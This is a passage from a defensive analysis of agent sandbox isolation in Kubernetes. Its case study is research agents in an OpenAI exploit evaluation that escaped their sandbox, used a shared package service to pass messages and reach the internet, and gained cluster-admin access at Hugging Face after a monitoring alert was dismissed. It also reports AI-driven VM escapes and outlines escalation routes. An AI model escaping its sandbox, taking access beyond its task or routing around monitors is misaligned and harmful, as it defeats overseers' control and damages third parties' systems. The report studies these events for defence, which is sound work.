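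These tokens were valid for 24 hours. According to trackr.live, the newer restriction on token audiences would very likely not have blocked the request, because almost every pod on a node has a token meant for the API server. The token mechanism worked as designed, and how much access the agents gained depended on the permissions of the accounts on that node.

The storage driver's account could create pods anywhere in the cluster because somebody had given it a cluster-wide RBAC role. The API server applied the role correctly, but the role should have granted only the permissions that storage work requires. Palo Alto Networks described this problem of powerful credentials on ordinary nodes in 2022. If the driver had to start helper pods, its role could have allowed that in a single Kubernetes namespace.

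Admission control was the last check before a privileged pod could start, and no rule rejected the one the agents requested. That pod gave them root on its node, and they later ran pods on eleven nodes. Pod Security Admission would have rejected the privileged pod at either its Baseline or Restricted level.

Enforcing one of those levels in most namespaces might not have been enough. Storage and networking software often needs privileged pods, so operators commonly exempt the namespaces where it runs. An account that can create pods in any namespace can create a privileged pod in an exempt one. To prevent this, an operator has to narrow the account's role or restrict which accounts can create privileged pods in the exempt namespaces.

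### Separation between clusters

Each Kubernetes cluster has its own API server, roles and admission rules, so an intruder who takes over one cluster should have to break into the next one separately. At Hugging Face this separation failed because several clusters accepted the same credential for an internal connector. The credential belonged to `system:masters`, a group whose members have unrestricted access to the cluster. According to Hugging Face, an agent that obtained the credential had cluster-admin access to two clusters within one second.

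OpenAI gives a slightly lower figure, reporting administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another. The companies may be counting the same access differently, but on either count the agents crossed from one cluster to another. OpenAI adds that the access system listed about 54 Kubernetes destinations, though the agents could not necessarily control all of them. The agents went from running code in a single worker to having administrator and host-level access in several clusters in under 13 hours.

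The connector's credential was in a Secret that contained 136 keys. RBAC can restrict access to a whole Secret but not to individual values inside it, so an account that needed one key could read them all. The same Secret held a key to the company's private network. The agents used that key to connect an outside machine to it and get past the network restrictions around Hugging Face's source code.

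They also found a private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. Unlike a stolen token, which expires, a stolen signing key lets its holder issue new tokens until every service stops trusting the key. Encrypting stored Secrets would not have prevented the theft, because the API server decrypts a Secret for any account with permission to read it. trackr.live recommends keeping such a key in a service that signs tokens, never releases the key, and checks what each token would allow.

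### The build pipeline

The build pipeline turns source code into the software that a company runs and distributes. Its controls should keep unapproved changes out of production, even if an intruder can write to the source code. The agents had a credential with write access to a few of Hugging Face's internal repositories. They changed one of these repositories and proposed merging the change.

This boundary mostly held. According to trackr.live, a policy on what the pipeline may execute stopped malicious changes to the build scripts. OpenAI's account shows that some protection was missing, because the proposal triggered an automated run that made a network connection for the agents. But nobody merged the change, and it did not reach production. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company checked its container images and published packages and found them clean.

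After accepting the credential behind a change, the pipeline's policy also checked what the change would do, which most of the failed controls did not. An admission rule against privileged pods would have been a similar check inside the cluster.

### Access that somebody had already granted

After gaining a foothold at Hugging Face, the agents got most of their further access by using permissions and credentials that the company's systems accepted as valid. Upgrading Kubernetes, runc or the kernel would not have narrowed the storage driver's role or replaced the shared connector credential.

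OpenAI's own infrastructure failed partly for a different reason, an unpatched shared kernel. On 19 July, agents there used CVE-2026-53362, a recently published Linux kernel flaw, to escape an Artifactory container and gain root on its node. They became cluster-admin and created a privileged pod in a research cluster. With cloud credentials from a compromised machine, they also read 956 secrets from a separate storage service. Broad credentials thus increased the damage, as they had at Hugging Face.

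As Horatau points out, the cleanup after the earlier compromise had also left behind what someone needed to repeat it. Earlier agents had left signing-key material in a part of Artifactory that anyone in the environment could read. Agents from another internal model found this material and used it to make themselves administrators of the service again.

*Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark) describes a smaller intrusion on 29 May 2026 that followed a similar pattern. It began with a flaw (CVE-2026-39987) in marimo, a program for interactive Python notebooks. The attacking agent then used an exposed Docker socket, the interface through which programs manage containers on a machine, to escape its container and reach Kubernetes credentials. Access to a Docker socket usually amounts to root on the host, so the agent did not need a kernel or runtime flaw to escape. Sysdig,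 the security company that published the case on 4 June, calls it a fully automated attack with no human at the keyboard. That claim is less certain than the cause of the escape, because Sysdig sells cloud security products and an outsider cannot easily tell an agent from a fast human with scripts.

### Alerts that reached nobody in time

Hugging Face's monitoring system linked the agents' activities, but it did not raise the alert's priority or call the engineer on duty. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Trackr.live attributed the failure to how the alert was routed, since the system had detected the activity.

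OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of its research network. Staff correctly traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run, and two weeks later agents were running code at Hugging Face.

The right decision was harder to see in June than it is now. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an alert about attack-like behaviour was not an obvious sign that something had gone wrong. This is a reason to base alerts for such tests on which boundary an agent has crossed. For example, an alert could fire when an agent acts as administrator of a shared service, which is outside its task, but not when it scans a target inside its sandbox, which may be part of its task.

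When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Other operators would benefit from having such a model ready before an incident.

### An ordinary failure, or a different kind of attacker?

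Horatau sees the incident as a failure of isolation and operations that most security engineers would recognize. He argues that OpenAI trained its agents to be persistent, gave them a shared service with internet access, and did not plan for the sandbox failing. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* takes a similar view and recommends familiar remedies, such as least privilege and short-lived credentials. trackr.live adds that a human with the shared connector credential would have reached the same clusters "by lunch".

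OpenAI argues that organizations can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or that attackers have limited attention. Agents can pass on what they learn and combine weaknesses that look minor when assessed separately. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions failed, but Hugging Face said that agents let an attacker try many more routes and replace the failed ones faster.

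Wijk and colleagues' findings support OpenAI on this point. Agents working together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, in part because some risked their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the others. A person attacking a company has to choose which unlikely routes are worth the time, but hundreds of agents can try many of them.

Horatau's reading better explains why the boundaries at Hugging Face failed. A cluster that admitted an unauthorized privileged pod and shared a cluster-admin credential with its neighbour was not hardened, although OpenAI writes that its agents attacked "hardened production environments". Horatau's argument accounts less well for the previously unknown flaws, including at least four in Artifactory and two in Hugging Face's dataset workers. Fast patching cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported, so an operator has to assume that an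 agent will sometimes gain an initial foothold.

The two readings lead to much the same repairs, but they differ on how long an operator can leave a mistake in place. An over-broad role might once have gone unexploited for years because no attacker happened to find it. At Hugging Face, agents found and used one within a day of first running code on a worker. It is safer to plan for that pace on clusters that run untrusted code, even though the mistakes are old ones.

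### What OpenAI and Hugging Face changed

Both companies began repairs within days. The table gives the main changes that they had reported by the end of August 2026.

| Weak point | Change | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Shared package service | Removed Artifactory from the research containers | OpenAI |
| Evaluation network | Limited outbound connections to approved destinations, with separate controls at the sandbox and the cluster | OpenAI |
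| Isolation of agents' code | Required virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted code | OpenAI |
| Node identity | Blocked every pod from the metadata service | Hugging Face |
| Admission | Added stricter admission controls | Hugging Face |
| Stolen credentials | Replaced the affected ones, began replacing others as a precaution, and rebuilt the compromised nodes | Hugging Face |
| Response to alerts | Set serious alerts to call a responder within minutes on any day | Hugging Face |
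| Oversight of agents | Extended automated monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluations, with staff on call at all hours | OpenAI |

Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement after studying the incident closely, so the claim is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would handle an attack that looks different.

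OpenAI also stopped all use of the research model on 25 July and is changing how it trains later ones. In a preliminary experiment, the instructions and software from OpenAI's products reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. This fits the Siren results, in which clear rules greatly reduced attempts to leave a sandbox. The 100-fold reduction also means that the July agents were far more likely to attack than the same models would be in OpenAI's products, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do this.

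Stronger sandboxes alone would probably not have prevented the intrusion. The agent with root on its virtual machine could not connect to the internet directly, and it got out through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI had deliberately made available to it. A separate kernel for each agent would have left that service in place, so OpenAI's removal of Artifactory matters as much as the move to virtual machines.

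## A separate kernel for each agent

Giving each agent a separate kernel protects against exploits of a shared kernel, such as Copy Fail. gVisor, Kata Containers and Firecracker are the best-known open-source projects that keep a workload's system calls away from the node's kernel. They do this in different ways and leave different parts of the host exposed.

### What stands between the workload and the host

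gVisor, which Google developed, is a program that does a kernel's job. It runs on the node as an ordinary process, receives the workload's system calls and answers most of them itself. It still needs the host kernel for such things as memory and file data, but it makes a much narrower range of calls than a normal container does. An agent would usually need one flaw in gVisor and another in the part of the host kernel that gVisor can reach.

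Kata Containers runs each pod in a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. If an agent exploits a flaw in that kernel, it gains control of a machine that contains only its own pod. On the host, KVM, a part of the Linux kernel, uses the processor's virtualization features to run the guest. A virtual machine monitor, which is an ordinary program on the host, imitates the disks, network cards and other devices that the guest uses.

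Firecracker, from Amazon, is a virtual machine monitor that emulates very few devices. It doesn't manage pods, so it isn't a direct alternative to Kata, which can use Firecracker as its monitor. Edera, which sells a competing product, points out in *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* that Kata's default monitor is QEMU, a much larger program that can emulate many kinds of hardware. Two clusters running Kata can therefore expose quite different amounts of code.

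| Runtime | What answers the workload's system calls | Host software still exposed to the workload |
|---|---|---|
| runc | The host kernel | Everything that seccomp and the other settings allow |
| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel program | gVisor, and the host calls it makes |
| Kata with QEMU | A guest Linux kernel | KVM, QEMU's many devices, and host code that handles the guest's network traffic |
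| Kata with Firecracker | A guest Linux kernel | KVM, Firecracker's few devices, and the same kind of network code |

The host kernel appears in some form in every row.

### What the extra layer costs

Each system call takes longer under gVisor, so programs that make many calls slow down most. This is a drawback for coding agents, because installing packages and compiling software involve opening thousands of small files. A script that mostly does arithmetic slows down much less.

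With Kata, each pod needs memory for a second kernel, and its virtual machine has to boot before the container can start. Starting any new pod adds about a second of overhead, according to Kubernetes. That delay is fine for a web service, but a person waiting for an idle agent to resume will notice it.

How much work the operator has to do also depends on the cloud provider. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) compares the three largest managed Kubernetes services. Google's offers gVisor as a managed feature, and Microsoft's offers Kata on nodes that run Microsoft's own Linux distribution. Amazon's had no managed option in late 2026, so its customers had to install gVisor or Kata and keep it patched themselves.

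### Agent Sandbox manages sandboxes but does not isolate them

Agent Sandbox, the Kubernetes add-on announced in March 2026, provides a way to request and manage sandboxes. It doesn't add a fourth kind of isolation, because the runtime the operator chooses isolates the sandboxes.

The add-on defines four types of object. A Sandbox describes one long-running pod with a stable name and, if needed, its own storage. A SandboxTemplate is a reusable blueprint that includes the container image and network rules. A SandboxWarmPool keeps sandboxes running in advance, and a SandboxClaim takes one of them for a session. According to Red Hat, a claim on a warm pool takes milliseconds, and the pool then starts a replacement. The operator has to keep idle pods running to get this speed.

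Red Hat, which released its own build of Agent Sandbox in July 2026, says the project "does not by itself provide a hardened security boundary", because without Kata the workload still runs on the node's kernel. The administrator turns on Kata with a single field in the template. Developers' requests look the same either way, so a developer can't tell from a successful claim whether the sandbox has its own kernel.

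The project is still young. In March it was in development under SIG Apps, the Kubernetes group responsible for running applications, and Podala Narasimha's example from October uses an alpha version of its API. Features also differ between builds. Kubernetes said in March that an idle sandbox could shut down and later resume where it left off, while in July Red Hat listed suspending and resuming among future updates. Google already sells a managed version that uses gVisor and blocks network traffic by default.

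A Sandbox object contains a pod specification, so permission to create Sandboxes is close to permission to create pods, which can give access to Secrets and service accounts in the same Kubernetes namespace. It is safer to let an agent's platform create only claims and to reserve templates for administrators. Pod Security Admission still checks the resulting pod, but it does not check which runtime the pod uses. An operator who wants every agent to have its own kernel therefore needs an admission rule that requires a runtime that provides one.

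### A diagnostic agent in the October 2026 design

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* is a reference design for agents that look after a cluster. Podala Narasimha, an independent researcher, holds that "the model is not a security boundary" and assumes that an attacker who plants instructions in something the agent reads can control all of the agent's later choices. The limits on the agent therefore have to hold whatever it tries.

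Suppose an online shop's checkout service starts returning errors, and an alert triggers a diagnostic agent to find out why. The service runs in a Kubernetes namespace called `prod-payments`. The design splits the agent into two pods, a reader and a planner. The reader examines logs and measurements, which may contain planted instructions, and sends the planner a structured summary. The planner decides what to do without ever seeing the raw text.

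Neither pod can reach the API server over the network. Each request goes to a gateway, which checks the tool, its arguments, and the agent and user behind the request. If the gateway approves, it forwards the request to a tool server, which holds the Kubernetes credential. By default that credential has a read-only role confined to particular Kubernetes namespaces. The role does not allow access to Secrets or RBAC objects, running commands in pods, or issuing service account tokens, since each offers a direct way to gain more privilege. If the agent needs to change something, a tool server may have a narrow write role, but never a cluster-wide one.

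The agent writes a short script to compare the times of the errors with recent releases. A tool server requests a new gVisor or Kata sandbox for the session, and the script runs there instead of in the agent's own pod. The sandbox is in a Kubernetes namespace where no role applies. Its container runs as an ordinary user with no capabilities and a read-only file system, apart from a small work folder. It can use at most one processor core and 1 GiB of memory, and it has no connection to the outside.

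The design also turns off the service account token that Kubernetes would normally supply to the sandbox. The script has no reason to call the API server, and a token would let it act there under a valid identity. A separate kernel would not prevent this, because a credential still works from inside a virtual machine. At Hugging Face, valid credentials gave the agents most of their access.

The table follows the agent through the actions it might attempt in production.

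| Action | Result | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Read the checkout service's logs | Allowed | Gateway and read-only role |
| Read a Secret | Refused | No role or tool gives access |
| Run the generated script | Allowed in a new sandbox | gVisor or Kata, with no token |
| Propose a configuration change | Allowed, but a person must merge it | Review of the proposal |
| Restart the service | Waits for a person to approve that exact request | Gateway |
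| Reduce the service to zero copies | Refused | Gateway and admission rule |
| Delete the service's Deployment | Refused | Admission rule |
| Change workloads in the agents' own namespace or the cluster's system namespaces | Refused | Admission rule |

The refusals by admission rule come from a sample ValidatingAdmissionPolicy. The API server applies this policy, so it still works if the agent steals a token and bypasses the gateway. The namespaces for agents, tools and sandboxes also have the Restricted pod security level, so the API server would refuse a privileged pod or one that mounts the host's files.

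The sample needs work before anyone uses it. It applies only to service accounts in the `agents` namespace, but in this design the tool servers, which run in another namespace, make the changes. Podala Narasimha says elsewhere that the rules should also match tool identities, so an operator who copies the sample has to add those identities. The sample also covers only Deployments and StatefulSets. A narrow role for the tool server would limit the damage from both gaps.

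One of the monitoring rules stops any process in a sandbox that tries to open a token file, using a tool that watches the host kernel. Under gVisor or Kata, a different kernel handles much of the sandbox's file access, so the tool might not detect the attempt. Leaving the token out of the sandbox is stronger protection than this rule.

### What evaluation the design has

Podala Narasimha analyzes the design on paper. A matrix matches each of ten threats with at least two layers that address it. Four walkthroughs trace specific attacks through the design. In one, an attacker plants an instruction in a log to reduce the checkout service to zero copies, but would have to defeat several separate controls to succeed.

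Nobody has measured how often attacks get through or how much the gateway and sandbox slow the agent down, and the paper reports no attempt by outside testers to break the design. Podala Narasimha acknowledges these gaps and proposes experiments to fill them. The most useful would turn off the upper layers one at a time to see whether the lower ones still work without them, because the matrix assumes that the layers fail independently. The runc flaw that let an attacker bypass both AppArmor and SELinux shows how that assumption can fail.

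Podala Narasimha also lists the remaining risks. An agent can do harm with actions the rules permit, for example by proposing a subtly bad change that a tired reviewer approves. It can send data to the model's provider, because it must be able to reach the model. The isolation runtime may also have a flaw.

### Three escapes from one virtual machine

Trail of Bits, a security company, tested that last risk in August 2026, using early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI trained the model for exploit development and advanced security research, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) describes asking the model to break out of a QEMU/KVM virtual machine on his Linux development computer and read a file on the host. He credits it with three escapes.

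For the first escape, the agent used a flaw in the host's kernel that had become public a few weeks earlier (CVE-2026-53359). No public exploit existed, so the agent built its own. Dinaburg then installed every kernel update available for his distribution, Debian 12. For the second escape, the agent combined two flaws in libslirp, a library that gives virtual machines a network connection. One had a CVE (CVE-2026-9539) but no fix in Debian 12. The library's developers had fixed the other without giving it a CVE, and that fix hadn't reached Debian 12 either.

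Dinaburg next built the newest versions of QEMU and libslirp himself, leaving out features he didn't need. The agent searched the source code and, in a session of about 12 hours, found a third way out. This escape used three previously unknown flaws and one that the kernel's developers had fixed without recognizing it as a security problem.

Several details make the result weaker than "three escapes" suggests.

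- The first attempt locked up the host before the agent could read the file. Dinaburg had no doubt that a revised version would have worked, but nobody saw it work.
- The agent started outside the virtual machine and logged in to it. Dinaburg chose this because he expected crashes, and he could check a final exploit for cheating. But an agent inside the machine would have stopped when the host did, and would have known less about it. Dinaburg also restarted the computer by hand whenever it froze.
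- The host ran with some processor protections off. The agent tried to exploit this and found the method too unreliable, so it seems to have contributed little.

It was also one computer, running an older Debian release that its owner had chosen for stability. Kata normally connects its virtual machines to the network without libslirp, so the second escape is weaker evidence about Kubernetes than the third.

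Even so, the second escape worked although Dinaburg had installed the updates his distribution offered, which suggests that patching at an ordinary pace may not be enough to make a virtual machine a reliable boundary. One of the two flaws had no CVE for a vulnerability scanner to match. The third escape took far more effort, but the agent did that work. Dinaburg concludes that people can no longer count on an ordinary virtual machine to contain a capable enough agent.

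That is a fair conclusion for a specialized hacking model that has hours to work and a task that tells it to escape, but it doesn't mean virtual machines are no better than containers. *SandboxEscapeBench* agents often got out of badly configured containers quickly, while this agent needed hours and a chain of four flaws. AppArmor, a smaller layer of defense, also worked during the test. It restricted what the host's printing service could do, so the agent could not finish exploiting a known flaw it had found there.

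### Firecracker in August and in November

The same agent also attacked Firecracker and did not escape. According to Edera's account of the test, the agent locked up the host completely through flaws in the virtualization code that Firecracker shares with other monitors. On a cluster node, a lockup like that would stop every pod. In August, Firecracker looked like the stronger boundary, though the evidence was limited to one agent on one host.

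On 15 October, researchers at the security firm pwn.ai published PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999). *PwnEscape* (Blanco, 2026) describes it as a flaw in how the host's Linux kernel processes checksum information that a virtual machine supplies with its network traffic. *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* (Guyot, 2026) gives it a severity score of 9.3 and reports that, as of 19 October, Debian was publishing fixes and hosting companies had begun restarting servers.

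Paulos Yibelo of pwn.ai found the flaw while attacking Vercel Sandbox, a commercial service for running agents' code. Each sandbox is a Firecracker microVM with its own kernel, and the code runs in a container inside it, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the flaw let a sandbox in Vercel's live service read host memory, but that running code on the host worked only in laboratory tests.

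On 8 November, OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026) reported a demonstration that used PwnEscape to escape a Firecracker virtual machine and run code as root on the host. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* described the flaw as undercutting layered sandboxes. That seems right for this set of layers. The setup had a dedicated guest kernel and a very small monitor, but the host's kernel still handled the guest's network traffic, and the flaw was in that code.

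Firecracker's design still helps, because it removes most of the emulated devices in which an agent could look for flaws. That may be why GPT-5.6-Cyber failed against it. But an operator who runs Firecracker has to patch the host kernel as promptly as one who runs ordinary containers. Restarting a host also interrupts every sandbox on it, which is awkward for agents that run for weeks.

### When a vendor reports zero escapes

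Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* announces "Zero Escapes" for the company's product, which gives each workload its own kernel on top of a small hypervisor based on Xen. A hypervisor, such as Xen or KVM, is software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. Edera ran the 18 scenarios of *SandboxEscapeBench* on its own cluster and counted 16 as blocked and one as mitigated. The remaining one worked because the pod had the host's file system mounted, which let Edera's staff read and write the host's files from inside it. Edera regards this as the operator's mistake and advises forbidding such mounts.

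Edera ran 14 of the scenarios on a live cluster. It did not test the other four, which needed software that the product doesn't contain, and judged them from the product's architecture instead. Relying on the architecture is reasonable for an old kernel flaw when the product ships a newer kernel.

The choice of scenarios matters more, because all of them use old flaws or configuration errors. A patched cluster of ordinary containers that enforces the Baseline pod security level should therefore score about as well as Edera did. The result confirms that the product stops attacks on a shared kernel, but it provides little information about the hypervisor, the one part that an agent would have to defeat.

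Edera's second test is better because it was an open-ended search against the right target. The company gave Claude Opus 4.6 root access in a privileged pod, Edera's architecture documents and several days to work, and answered its questions. The agent examined the channels between its virtual machine and the hypervisor but never read the file on the host. However, the test used only one model and was run by the company that sells the product. In *SandboxEscapeBench*, Opus 4.6 was a much weaker attacker than Claude Mythos Preview.

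Edera also reports that Trail of Bits audited the product and found no high-priority issues. An outside audit is stronger evidence than an in-house test, but Edera provides the full report only on request.

Vercel's experience shows that the result of a security test can depend heavily on who does the testing. Its chief technology officer first had an open-weight model try to break out of the company's sandbox. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* reports that the model mapped the guest kernel and wrote a tool to search for flaws, but did not escape. In August, Vercel offered outsiders up to $1 million in total, and up to $50,000 per report. Within about two months, Yibelo had read host memory from the live service. The flaw was probably there during the first test too. Vercel deserves credit for paying people to prove it wrong, and a vendor's claim is more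 persuasive when outsiders have been offered money to disprove it and have failed.

Some claims are sound but narrow. In *Not affected by Copy Fail*, E2B, another sandbox vendor, bases its claim partly on having built its kernels without the affected feature. That is a good precaution, but it covers a single flaw, and an operator of ordinary containers could have taken it too. Red Hat's demonstrations are also narrow, since they show Kata confining particular attacks that break out of an ordinary container.

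### The NCSC's advice: several layers

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats a virtual machine as the minimum for agents. Its more recent advice, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, published in August 2026, goes further. This advice is interim and formal guidance will replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

The NCSC says that agents should always run in a sandbox. In *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, Turner describes a scale that ranges from no isolation, with the agent running beside other workloads, to dedicated hardware. The NCSC warns that an agent may discover a weakness in the sandbox itself, so it advises operators to use several layers and to check regularly that each is configured as intended. The right level of isolation depends on how much the agent may do without supervision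 and how much harm the operator could accept, so the NCSC doesn't ask everyone to buy separate machines.

NVIDIA also recommends separating the sandbox's kernel from the host's by using a microVM, Kata or a full virtual machine. According to the NCSC's advice, the kernel is one of several boundaries. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, lists the others as the network, the agent's actions on the machine, its credentials and the data it can see.

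For the network, the NCSC describes four levels:

1. The agent can connect to anything on the internet.
2. It can reach only approved destinations.
3. It can reach only the model's own service.
4. It has no outside access, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

OpenAI's evaluation network in July resembled level 2, and the agents there got out through the package service, which was an approved destination. Approving a destination in effect approves whatever it will fetch or forward for the agent. When Vercel announced its challenge, it similarly said that agents don't need to cross a virtual machine's boundary if the operator has overlooked one network path.

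For the riskiest work, the NCSC recommends a disconnected environment with the tools and information already downloaded. Dedicated hardware would also limit the damage from a flaw like PwnEscape. An agent could still read the host's memory, but no other customer's sandbox would be in it. Any credentials the host holds would still be exposed.

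## How often the boundaries failed, and what the counts show

Container runtimes, kernels, admission checks and virtual machines have each failed as a boundary at least once since 2018. In the table, a severity of "None" means the failure had no CVSS score when it happened.

| Boundary | Case | Cause | Access needed beforehand | Severity | Would another layer have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
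| Runtime | runc, 2019 | Code flaw | An image, or write access in a container that someone enters | 7.2 or 8.6 | Yes: user namespaces |
| Runtime | runc, 2024 | Code flaw | An image, or a container in which someone runs a command | 8.6 | Partly: user namespaces, SELinux |
| Runtime | runc, three flaws of 2025 | Code flaw | Mount settings or a Dockerfile | 7.3 each | Partly: user namespaces stop two |
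| Runtime | NVIDIA toolkit, three flaws | Code flaw | An image | 8.3 to 9.0 | Probably: a rule admitting only trusted images |
| Storage | Subpath mounts, 2018 and 2021 | Code flaw | Permission to create a pod | 9.6 and 8.8 | Partly: file permissions, for the first |
| Kernel | CVE-2022-0492 | Code flaw | Code in a container | 7.0 | Yes: AppArmor, SELinux or seccomp |
| Kernel | Dirty Pipe and Copy Fail | Code flaw | Code in a container | 7.8 each | Yes: a separate kernel |
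| Node identity | CVE-2025-5187 | Code flaw | Control of a node | 6.7 | Yes: an optional admission controller |
| Admission | Four bypasses, 2021 to 2024 | Code flaw | Permission to create pods or update nodes | 2.7 to 6.5 | Often no |
| Admission | ingress-nginx webhook, 2025 | Code flaw and excessive grant | A connection to the pod network | 9.8 | Probably: a network policy |
| Admission | Kyverno, four flaws of 2026 | Code flaw and excessive grant | For two of them, permission to write policies | 7.7 to 9.9 | Partly: a weaker account for Kyverno |
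| Authorization | API server relay, 2018 | Code flaw | Permission to open a connection | 9.8 | Unlikely |
| Authorization | `externalIPs` | Design flaw | Permission to create Services | 6.3 | Yes: DenyServiceExternalIPs |
| Authorization | Read access to `nodes/proxy` | Excessive grant | A token with that permission | None | No |
| Pod settings | SandboxEscapeBench, eight planted errors | Misconfiguration | Code in a container | None | Yes: the Baseline pod security level |
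| Cloud token | PocketOS | Excessive grant | A token left in a file | None | Yes: delayed deletion, added since |
| Node identity | Hugging Face, metadata service | Misconfiguration | Code in a worker pod | None | Partly: limits on what a node can read |
| Authorization | Hugging Face, storage driver | Excessive grant | A node's identity | None | Probably: pod security, outside exempt namespaces |
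| Cluster separation | Hugging Face, shared connector | Excessive grant | Read access to one Secret | None | No |
| Network | OpenAI's package service | Code flaw and excessive grant | Code in a sandbox | None | No |
| Virtual machine | PwnEscape | Code flaw | Code in a microVM | 9.3 | Partly: dedicated hardware |

In seven of the 21 rows, an agent needs only to run code in its pod or sandbox, or to connect to the pod network, both of which it can do from the start.

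In ten rows, another layer would have stopped the failure, or probably would have, but nearly all of those layers are optional. The operator has to request user namespaces, choose a pod security level or write the network policy, so a cluster with Kubernetes' default settings would have had few of these layers.

Code flaws fill most of the table, but they may not be the most common cause, because researchers publish code flaws while companies rarely disclose their own roles that grant too much access. Six rows involve no code flaw, and three of them are in the table only because Hugging Face described its intrusion in detail. None of the six has a severity score, so an operator who ranks repairs by CVSS would miss them.

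### The official list on 26 August 2026

Kubernetes publishes a list of the CVEs that its security committee has announced. On 26 August 2026, the list had 91 entries. The years below come from the CVE identifiers and can be earlier than the year of the announcement.

| Year | Entries | Of these, in ingress-nginx |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 4 | 0 |
| 2018 | 4 | 0 |
| 2019 | 12 | 0 |
| 2020 | 15 | 1 |
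| 2021 | 10 | 4 |
| 2022 | 4 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 2 |
| 2024 | 9 | 1 |
| 2025 | 15 | 6 |
| 2026, to 26 August | 8 | 6 |

Grouped by component, going by the titles, the same 91 entries look like this. A few could reasonably go in another row.

| Component | Entries |
|---|---|
| ingress-nginx | 21 |
| Other add-ons, drivers and tools that ship separately | 12 |
| Nodes and storage volumes | 20 |
| API server | 12 |
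| Admission control | 8 |
| Command-line tool and Go client library | 5 |
| Controller manager, which runs the built-in controllers | 4 |
| Other | 9 |

More than a third of the list concerns software that a cluster may not run. Seven titles name Windows, and an operator with only Linux nodes can ignore those flaws. Without ingress-nginx, the yearly count peaks at 14 in 2020 and falls to two in 2026, both in network storage drivers. Within five weeks of that count, the project announced three more flaws, all in its core software, according to Last Week in Kubernetes Development and Yadav. According to stack.watch, another flaw in ingress-nginx became public on 5 November, more than seven months after the project's cut-off for fixing that software.

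The list also omits flaws in much of the software that isolates an agent. It has no entries for runc, the NVIDIA toolkit or the Linux kernel, because other groups maintain them and announce their flaws separately. It includes only two of the runtime and storage flaws in the table of cases, both in subpath mounts. Copy Fail and the Kyverno flaws are also missing. A scanner that uses only this list could report no open flaws on a node that any agent could escape.

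The official Kubernetes list is also incomplete for the project's own software. stack.watch dates a flaw in Kubernetes' Java client library to 23 July 2026, but the official list still did not include it a month later. Private aggregators, by contrast, include too much. For 2023, stack.watch counts 22 Kubernetes flaws where the official list has ten, partly because it sorts by publication date and includes CRI-O, a separate container runtime. It also files a flaw in an unrelated Chinese audit product under Kubernetes.

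### Why a high count may mean more readers

A CVE count depends on how many flaws exist and how many people look for them. Kubernetes (2022) linked the rise in its CVEs to "the growing number of eyes" on the project. One 2019 entry has an auditor's reference number in its title, so at least part of that year's total came from a commissioned review.

Both explanations apply to ingress-nginx. Wiz's reports of March 2025 probably drew more people to the code, but attention alone would not explain why they kept finding the same kind of error.

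Counts for the Linux kernel are even harder to interpret. In July 2026 the kernel's maintainers published 432 CVEs in two days, according to SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026). Their definition covers any weakness that affects confidentiality, integrity or availability, so it includes many ordinary bugs, most of which will not help anyone escape a container.

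In August, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, published a graph of CVEs fixed per release. The figure averaged about 500 for Linux 6.9 to 6.19, then passed 1,000 with 7.0 and 1,500 with 7.2, according to *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), a report on the Russian site linux.org.ru. These are old flaws that developers fixed during each cycle, so the rise doesn't mean that Linux 7.2 is three times as dangerous as 6.19, and if anything it has fewer of those flaws.

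The same caution applies to a low CVE count. A small sandbox runtime may have few CVEs because its code is short and carefully written, or because few people have tried to break it. A thorough attack that failed, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber's attempt on Firecracker, is better evidence of security than a low count.

### How long clusters stay unpatched

The Kubernetes project releases a new version every four months and supports each for about a year. Support for version 1.34 ended on 27 October 2026, according to Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending November 01, 2026* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell longer support for old versions on their managed services. The project's working group on long-term support has closed, according to Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending October 11, 2026* (2026).

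Datadog's *A 2025 look at real-world Kubernetes version adoption* (2025) counted the Kubernetes versions that the monitoring company's customers were running on 1 October 2025. It found 78% of hosts on versions with standard support, 19% on versions with extended support and 3% on unsupported versions. In 2022, most hosts were on unsupported versions. Wiz's *Kubernetes Security Report* (2025) found only 54% of clusters on supported versions, up from 42% in its previous edition.

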